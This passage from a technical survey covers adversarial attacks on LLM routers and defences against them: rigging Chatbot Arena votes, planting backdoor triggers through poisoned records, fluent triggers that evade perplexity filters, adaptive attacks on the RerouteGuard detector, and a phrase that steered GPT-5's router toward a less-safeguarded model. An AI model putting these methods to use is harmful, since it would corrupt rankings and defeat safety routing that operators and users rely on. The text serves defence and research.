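With only one or two routers per family, nobody can separate the effect of the design from that of the network's size, its embedding or its threshold. Tang and colleagues add three more public routers that rank models by a predicted score: GraphRouter, RouterDC and P2L, which predicts a leaderboard for each query. The net rerouting rate is the average rise in the expensive models' share of queries, divided by the share that had gone to cheap models. Over six benchmarks, it is about 82% for BERT, 88% for MF, 77% for RouterDC,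 65% for GraphRouter and 22% for P2L. The four scoring-based routers span 66 points, a wider gap than between any two families in the upward tests above. P2L's rate may be low partly because it already sent two-thirds of queries to expensive models, but GraphRouter sent nearly as many and most of its remaining queries still moved to them.

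## Tampering with the records a router learns from

A trigger works only on queries that the attacker writes or intercepts. Poisoning, which means tampering with the records a router learns from, can also change the router's choices on other people's queries, and it keeps working until someone finds the false records.

Many records come from the public through sites such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote and a dishonest vote looks much like an unusual preference. A model's maker has a motive to tamper because it earns more when routers choose its model. Companies already use Chatbot Arena's rankings in their marketing, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Private records are also vulnerable if a router learns from its own traffic. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues, without reporting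 a test, that an attacker who injects queries and influences which model answers them may be able to bias later training.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

In 2025 two teams published simulations of vote rigging, both based on about 1.7 million real votes. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues also worked with the site's developers on defences. The site hides the models' names until people have voted, but the team's software recognised a given model's answers with over 95% accuracy.

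In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the attacker votes only when the target model appears. Six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took between 163 and 903 votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Raising the 129th-placed model by four places took only 381, because models with few votes are easier to move. Any one model appears in only about one contest in 64, so the attacker needed 206,000 contests for the first of these two rises and 24,000 for the second.

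Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who promotes a target model by voting in every contest, including those between other models. This works because Chatbot Arena estimates all the models' strengths together, so a false result between two other models also shifts the target's position. With 20,000 rigged votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but this average is about 2,000 votes per place. The simulation also assumes that the attacker always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

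Neither team trained a router on the rigged votes, so their figures measure movement on a leaderboard. That movement can still affect a router, because Ong and colleagues used Arena scores to class models as strong or weak. If rigged votes pushed a model from the third tier into the second, it would change from weak to strong, and all its contests decided by honest votes would get new labels too. Most changes in rank wouldn't reclassify a model. The Decoder reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, but both models were versions of GPT-4 and would almost certainly have stayed in the top tier.

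The teams warned Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a test for malicious users, and it was adding reCAPTCHA and logins. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. In July 2025 they strengthened the checks for duplicate conversations and for answers that reveal a model's identity, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

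Publishing the votes lets outsiders check for rigging but also helps attackers. In the realistic simulation by Min and colleagues, attackers with the past votes gained about five places, while those with only the published scores gained about three. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Its replacement, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), promises only a fraction of the site's data.

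### Backdoors in three routers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned records and shows only when a query contains a particular phrase. Lin and colleagues tried to plant one in the SW, MF and causal-LLM routers, using the Arena votes and 30% of the GPT-4 verdicts as records. They added a short meaningless phrase to a tenth of the simple queries and labelled the strong model the winner for each. The success rate is how often the router chose the strong model for test queries containing the phrase.

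| Router | Success rate | Success rate, altered queries picked at random | Accuracy lost on ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SW, longer phrase | 1.31% | – | 0.00% |
| MF | 85.91% | 77.50% | 0.20% |
| Causal LLM | 97.93% | 92.18% | 4.79% |

Except in the random version, the altered queries were those on which the strong model had the lowest win rates. Adding the phrase to queries for routers with clean records changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the high success rates must come from the poisoning. MF kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary queries, so an operator would have little chance of noticing its backdoor.

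A dishonest voter would find it difficult to plant enough false records to make up a tenth of the data. The two sources together hold about 100,000 records, so the experiment may have used as many as 10,000 false ones, and a voter can't choose which models to compare or change the GPT-4 verdicts.

Lin and colleagues didn't test smaller shares of poisoned records, but work on other language models suggests that fewer might be enough. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of a model's training data and raised the model's rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Both findings are most relevant to the causal-LLM router because it is a fine-tuned language model.

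### Does SW have nothing to implant?

Lin and colleagues give a second reason for SW's resistance, besides its lack of learned parameters. They argue that the boundary between the queries it sends to each model is close to a straight line, so a short phrase rarely pushes a query across it.

The phrase probably has little effect on SW because SW's nearly equal weights average the poisoned records together with all the others. SW's straight boundary can't be the reason, because MF's boundary is also straight for a fixed pair of models, and the attack on MF succeeded 86% of the time. MF also starts from a ready-made embedding, as SW does, so a phrase of a few words must change the embedding in a way that a router can use.

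A system that looks things up can be attacked even if it has no parameters. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on databases that a language model retrieves texts from. The attacks often succeeded with very few poisoned entries and without any training. A kNN router also retrieves entries from a store, so the same kind of attack should work on it, although Lin and colleagues didn't test one.

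SW's score of zero may also be largely due to its threshold. A router that sent every query to the weak model would have zeros in all three columns of the table, just as SW does. Lin and colleagues say training determined the threshold, but SW isn't trained, so it's unclear how they set its threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could matter. Suppose the strong class won 22 of every 100 records and the attacker adds ten false wins for it. SW's typical win rate rises from 0.22 to 32 / 110 = 0.291. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.224, nearly every query goes to the strong model, with or without the phrase. If the operator raises the threshold to the new median, the phrase could start to work. If the phrase raises a query's similarity, S, to the poisoned records by 0.1, their weights rise by 26% and the win rate reaches 0.307. That 1.6-point rise is as large as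 the average shift from the triggers that moved most of SW's weak-model queries on GSM8K. The 0.1 is a guess, but SW's resistance needs testing at a threshold that splits the traffic before anyone relies on it.

### How far a false record reaches

This comparison includes measurements of poisoned routers only for SW, MF and the causal-LLM router. The rest is reasoning from the routers' decision rules.

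In a kNN router, a false record affects only the queries near it, but it can decide which model those queries go to. With k = 5, three planted neighbours form a majority, and they can also decide the choice when the router averages scores. Suppose the planted records mark the strong model right and the weak one wrong, while both models got the two genuine neighbours right. The strong model then averages 1.0 and the weak one 0.4, a lead that exceeds the price penalty of about 0.3 used earlier. With k = 100 and 97 such genuine neighbours, the lead would be only 0.03. A small region of the store may still receive a large share of the queries. If a fifth of a company's customers ask how to reset a password, a few false records near that question could affect a fifth of its queries.

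The same three records have almost no effect in SW. Even if they match the query exactly, they hold only about 0.05% of the total weight and can raise a win rate of 0.22 by less than 0.0004. Thousands of false records have a larger effect because they change the win rate for every query, as the calculation above shows.

Cluster routers come in between, because a false record affects every query in its cluster but the cluster's other records dilute it. Eagle, a router described in *Doing More with Less*, adds a model's overall rating to a rating based on the nearest past queries. A false vote therefore has a slight effect on all queries and a stronger one on similar queries.

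A few unrelated false records only add noise to the training of a classifier or scorer, but false records that share a consistent pattern can teach the router a rule that it applies to every query with that pattern, whatever the subject. The backdoor tests measured this effect in MF and the causal-LLM router. It very likely occurs in BERT too, since training also changes that network to fit its labels.

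In reward-guided routers such as Zooter, one reward model produces all the labels, so tampering with that model could change all of Zooter's roughly 288,000 ratings at once. A bonus for one maker's answers would work like the length bonus described earlier, favouring that maker's model on every query. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a dishonest annotator flips preference labels, and models trained on the altered labels write noticeably longer answers. That experiment tested models that write answers, so the effect on a router is an inference.

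### Checks on the records

The simplest check is to limit how many records any one source can contribute, which requires the operator to store the source with each record. With a limit of 20 records per voter, planting 10,000 takes 500 accounts. A kNN router also needs a limit within each neighbourhood, because an attacker can control a region with three of the five neighbours, well under the limit of 20. If each source can supply only one of the five, the attacker needs three accounts for every region they want to control.

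Duplicate checks suit kNN routers especially well, because planted neighbours must be close to the target query and so tend to be close to each other. The operator can merge near-identical queries and count them once. Arena's check uses hashes, which normally match only identical text, so a router's operator would also need to compare embeddings to catch near-identical queries. Duplicate checks also make rigging more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, mostly for software to recognise the target model. If the site rejected or discounted repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost about $2.20, or roughly $53,000 for the 24,000 contests that moved the lowest-ranked model up four places.

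Tests for suspicious voters are easier to evade. Min and colleagues found that suspending anyone who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one crude attack. A statistical test comparing each voter's choices with normal voting also worked at first, but its detection rate fell to 20% when the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal.

They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the ranking, such as a win that was unlikely given the two models' scores. Even with the strictest setting, the target rose six or seven places. For a router, this filter could do more harm than good. A router learns where it can save money from records of a weak model beating a strong one, and the filter would delete many of them. It would keep the false records from the backdoor tests, because they show the strong model winning, as the ranking predicts.

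A better outlier check for a trained router compares each label with the prediction of a second router trained without data from that record's source. This check should catch the most effective backdoor in Lin and colleagues' tests, which added the label "strong wins" to the queries where the strong model was least likely to win. An attacker could avoid this by picking queries at random, but the attack's success rate would fall by six to eight percentage points. The operator can also search for phrases that almost always occur with one label. This would easily find a few odd words repeated across thousands of records, but a pattern in style or sentence structure would be harder to find.

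Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because the phrase that triggers it doesn't appear in the test queries. An operator who suspects a source can retrain the router without it and compare the two versions on that source's queries, which will contain the phrase if there is one. A sharp drop in win rates on those queries is a warning, although removing an honest source that covers an unusual subject could cause one too.

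Deleting a false record doesn't always undo its effect.

| Design | What the operator has to do after deleting the record |
|---|---|
| kNN | Nothing more, unless the system stores past choices |
| SW | Reset the threshold if many records have gone |
| Cluster router | Recompute the cluster's averages |
| BERT, MF, causal LLM | Retrain from a clean starting point and reset the threshold |
| Reward-guided router | Repair or replace the reward model, rate all the answers again and retrain |

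These steps follow from how each design uses its records, and none of the poisoning studies tested them on a router. A clean starting point matters for trained routers because further training on good records may leave a backdoor in place. *Be Kind, Rewrite* cites evidence that backdoors in language models can survive later safety training. An operator who keeps dated copies of the records and of each trained router can restore a version from before the false records arrived and use it while the new one trains.

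## Protecting a router in service

The first protections to add are limits on spending and use, because they are cheap and don't depend on how the router works.

### Limits outside the router

A spending cap limits what any attack can cost. In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) describe a strict version in which a meter checks before each call whether the remaining budget covers the amount reserved for that call. If it doesn't, the router picks a cheaper option. In their simulation of 4,800 requests, spending never went over the budget.

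A cap doesn't control who gets the strong model. If one user's triggers use up the day's budget by noon, everyone else gets the weak model for the rest of the day. Operators therefore also need to limit each user's calls to the strong model.

A router that accounts for the remaining budget can help when money is tight. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) compared a budget-aware router with a commercial one on 844 coding problems and found that the budget-aware router did much better at small budgets. At larger budgets, the commercial router's cost-saving mode did better, solving 732 problems for $1.62, although failed calls had lowered the budget-aware router's scores. The comparison used only one set of problems and included no triggers.

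Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often and giving them a separate threshold. They didn't test the idea, and there seem to be no published tests of it. Suppose ordinary users send 10% of their queries to the strong model, and the operator sets an alert for eight strong calls in 20 queries. Chance alone would set it off for about four users in 10,000, while an attacker whose trigger works 90% of the time would make about 18 strong calls. But real users' rates vary more than this example assumes, and someone who asks only hard questions would also set off the alert. An attacker can avoid it by opening a new account every five queries.

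### Filters for unnatural text

Many triggers are strings of unrelated words and symbols, which a filter can detect by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If an odd symbol with a probability of 0.0001 replaces the first token, the perplexity rises to 24. A small, old model such as GPT-2 can do the calculation, so the filter takes little compute.

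Zhang and colleagues measured average perplexity with and without triggers.

| Queries | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26.5 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| With a trigger found by search, sight of scores | 74.4 | 113.0 | 330.8 |
| With a trigger found by search, full access | 64.4 | 107.2 | 334.0 |
| With a readable trigger | 32.5 | 44.4 | 51.7 |

The filter is therefore likely to catch many triggers found by search but very few readable ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that adding just two readable words, "Respond quickly", to a harmful request made GPT-5's router choose a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

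A perplexity filter makes an attack harder to prepare but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can also search for fluent triggers. On GSM8K, Shafran and colleagues' filter at first caught 97% of queries with a trigger made for the SW router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. They then changed the search to favour triggers with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none of the queries with the new trigger they examined. The new triggers were somewhat weaker, with the average rerouting rate across the four RouteLLM routers and three benchmarks falling from 94% to 81%.

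The perplexity cut-off is also hard to set. Shafran and colleagues used 55, which is only slightly above the average for normal MT-Bench questions, so it would probably flag many of them. Zhang and colleagues used about 224, the highest perplexity they had found among normal queries in their chosen data. At that cut-off, the filter caught none of the altered MMLU questions. It also wrongly flagged normal questions in another test set, made up of real open-ended questions. Half of that set was normal, and the filter caught none of the readable triggers but had an accuracy of 0.43 against them, so it must have flagged about 14% of the normal questions.

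Shafran and colleagues consider two stronger measures, asking an LLM whether each query looks natural and having an LLM paraphrase every query before routing, but expect both to cost too much. If a call to the strong model costs 60 units, a call to the weak model costs 1 and a tenth of queries go to the strong model, the average query costs 6.9 units. Checking each query with the weak model would add about 14% to that cost, while checking with the strong model would cost more than the router saves. Paraphrasing can also make answers worse, and attackers can search for triggers that look natural to an LLM.

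Existing tools don't solve the problem either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged nearly all normal queries along with the altered ones, and Llama Guard did about as well as guessing. When the four routers voted on each query, 99% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded.

### A trained detector

RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, learns to tell whether two queries are of the same kind, normal or altered. They trained it as follows:

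1. They collected 11,557 real queries that all four routers had placed in the lower half of their win rates, and set a fifth aside for validation and testing.
2. They made 50 triggers with each of three attack methods, kept 30 of each for training and added them to normal queries.
3. They formed pairs of queries. A pair had the label 0 if both queries were normal or both altered, and 1 if it contained one of each. About half of the mixed pairs contained a query and its own altered version, which are the hardest to tell apart.
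4. They trained a small language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the label from the two queries' embeddings. Training also moved embeddings of the same kind closer together.

In service, the detector pairs each new query with four known normal ones. It blocks the query if it classifies at least three of the four pairs as mixed, and otherwise lets it through. The check takes 0.009 seconds, less than a quarter of the time the BERT router takes.

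When Zhang and colleagues trained the network to judge single queries instead of pairs, it still worked on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of normal MMLU and GSM8K questions.

The table shows each filter's accuracy, averaged over the three attack methods. Half the queries in every test were normal, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Test queries | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | RerouteGuard |
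|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out simple queries | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues report that RerouteGuard detects 100% of altered queries, but they don't give false-alarm rates for each benchmark. Their paper gives the average rate as below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion. The accuracy figures suggest a lower rate on these tests, at most about 1% on the simple queries. But the MT-Bench test had only 72 normal questions, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 4% could flag none of them by chance.

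The detector's false-positive rate appears to be higher on hard queries, which are the ones that need the strong model. Its accuracy was 0.96 on 11,421 queries that all four routers had rated as complex. If all of these were normal, as the description suggests, the detector wrongly flagged about 460 of them.

The test triggers were new to the detector but came from the same three methods as the training triggers, so how well it would catch triggers made by another method is unknown. When Zhang and colleagues let attackers adapt to the detector, those who could see only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded, while those with full access still rerouted 26% to 32% of queries, depending on the router. The detector may be weaker against score-only attackers than this result suggests, because their search scored each trigger alone rather than together with a question.

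The detector also has a 256-token limit, shorter than those of the BERT and causal-LLM routers. In all the tests, the trigger was at the start of the query. If the detector cuts off longer queries, an attacker could put the trigger after the first 256 tokens, where only the router would process it. An operator can prevent this by checking long queries in overlapping pieces, but this causes more false alarms.

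### Why most flags are wrong

When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 queries contain triggers, and the detector catches all 10 but also flags 2.5% of the normal queries. That adds about 250 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the flagged queries contain triggers.

| Altered queries per 10,000 | Normal queries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
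|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 4% |
| 100 | 248 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 225 | 82% |

Refusing every flagged query would turn away 250 honest requests to stop 10 altered ones. Shafran and colleagues mention sending flagged queries to the weak model instead. An attacker who wants the strong model then gains nothing, and honest users still get an answer. If a tenth of the 250 honest requests needed the strong model, about 25 of them would get a worse answer. The number would probably be higher, because the detector makes mistakes on hard queries.

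The weak model is a bad default for flagged prompts when the attacker is trying to reach it. On 250 harmful prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% and GPT-4o to 10.4%, so sending flagged prompts to Mixtral would give the attacker access to the less safe model. The default should be a cheap model with good safeguards, or the operator should screen for harmful requests before routing.

Flags are more informative when an operator counts them per user. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, only about one honest user in 700 would get four or more flags in 20 queries if false alarms were independent. But someone who writes one odd query tends to write others, so false alarms won't be fully independent, and a person should look at the queries before the operator restricts the account.

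### What to watch in each design

A router's choices can also get worse for reasons other than attacks. To notice this, an operator needs to know what the model that wasn't chosen would have answered. Lee and Wong call for shadow audits, which send a small random share of queries to every model. In the example where one model costs 60 units and the other 1, auditing 1% of traffic would add about 8% to the bill, not counting the cost of grading. If accuracy is 80%, an estimate from a hundred audited answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and one from a thousand has a standard error of about 1.3.

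The first thing to watch in a similarity-based router is how far queries are from their nearest past records. DecoR, the router in Lv and Sun's *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), sends a query to a strong default model when no past record is similar enough. If more and more queries go to the default, the traffic is moving away from the records. To measure similarity, DecoR lists the skills and fields of knowledge that the query needs and rates its difficulty. A record's score is the share of skills in common plus the share of fields in common, reduced by a quarter of that sum for each level by which the past query was easier. For example, a record that shares one of three skills and one of two fields starts at 0.83. If the past query was one level easier, the record scores 0.63 and passes the cut-off of 0.5. If it was two levels easier, the record scores 0.42 and fails.

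In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the nearest records guide a router on unfamiliar queries by removing one source dataset at a time from the records and then routing its queries. On RouterBench, a single other dataset supplied 78% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours on average, and it was rarely the best guide to which model to choose. After price penalties, kNN scored 0.6615, about the same as the 0.6618 from always using the best single model. Using the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter language model as the embedding raised the score to 0.7007, but this requires running most of that model on every query. Distance alone wouldn't reveal such misleading neighbours, but audits would, because the neighbours' average scores would stop matching the audited scores.

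For a classifier, an operator should track the share of queries that gets each label, which requires no grading, and check calibration on audited queries. If "strong model wins" normally gets 10% of 10,000 daily queries, chance moves that share by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 13% needs an explanation, which could be an attack or a new customer with hard questions. If the classifier predicted a win rate of about 60% for 200 audited queries and the strong model won only 90 of them (45%), the gap is too large to be chance, and the classifier is miscalibrated on those queries.

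Tracking every label matters because a classifier can drift towards a cheap model as easily as an expensive one. Lai and colleagues tested for overpayment and found that their classifier preferred the more expensive of two equally good models only 53% of the time. They attribute a classifier's preferences partly to fixed tie-breaking rules.

For a scoring-based router, the useful figures are each model's average score, the share of queries on which it scores highest, and the gap between the two highest scores. When the gap is small, a slight change in scores can change which model is chosen. On MixInstruct, a set of instructions whose answers have graded scores, the best two models' true scores were within 0.05 of each other on about 80% of queries. If an update raised the router's scores for one model by a few hundredths, that model could start receiving much of the traffic without being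 any better.

Correcting the scores can have the same effect. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) fits a separate correction for each model's predicted chance of success. Each correction preserves the order of that model's scores across queries but can change which model scores highest on a given query. If predictions of 0.70 and 0.65 for two models become 0.61 and 0.65, the router switches to the second model. An operator should therefore test the corrected router's choices and costs as well as its probabilities.

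### When to reset the threshold or retrain

A change in users or prompts can make a threshold wrong even if the models stay the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) found that models followed instructions less well as prompts changed over time and between groups of users. *RACER* (2026) sets a router's threshold from labelled queries so that misrouting stays below a chosen limit, but the guarantee covers only queries from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

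Changing a prompt template can make a threshold fail, as a test outside routing showed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used a threshold to decide when a model should answer and when it should abstain, with an error limit of 10%. A more formal template left the error rate at 7.8%, but one that asked for reasoning raised it to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples lowered the rate to 6.7%, partly because the model answered fewer questions. A router's operator should therefore check the threshold whenever the app's prompt template changes.

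Human grading is slow, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from another model. In a simulation, this raised the alarm sooner when questions became harder. But with one monitoring model the alarm took about 500 steps on average, so a sudden failure could affect many users before it was detected.

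Retraining is necessary when the relation between queries and results has changed, as it may after a model update. In Lee and Wong's simulation, which included two such updates, a router that kept refitting on its 700 most recent requests achieved 97.6% of the value possible with perfect knowledge. A router that refitted on its whole history did equally well, while one that never refitted achieved 96.9%. The gain is small, and Lee and Wong say the simulation can't show how large it would be with real models. All three routers used 98.4% of their computing budget, so an operator who monitored only budget use would have missed the difference.

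After a price change, the operator usually only needs to recompute the threshold α. The app in the arbitrage example spent 0.69 cents per query and sent 10% of queries to the strong model. If that model's price fell from 6 cents to 3, the operator could lower α until 20% of queries went to the strong model and stay within the same budget.

| Change | Threshold | Records and training |
|---|---|---|
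| More strong calls, audited results steady | Reset on recent traffic | None |
| Audited results worse on one kind of query | Reset after retraining | Add records of that kind and retrain |
| New prompt template | Check and probably reset | Retrain if audits show worse choices |
| Model updated or replaced | Reset once new results are in | Rerun stored queries and retrain any trained router that relies on the old results |
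| Price change | Recompute α or λ | Retrain only if labels or trained cost estimates depend on prices |

An operator should rule out an attack before resetting the threshold. Suppose an attacker puts triggers in a tenth of all queries, and the router gives those queries the highest predicted win rates. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the strong model's share of traffic back to 10%, only the attacker's queries will reach it, and every honest user will get the weak model.
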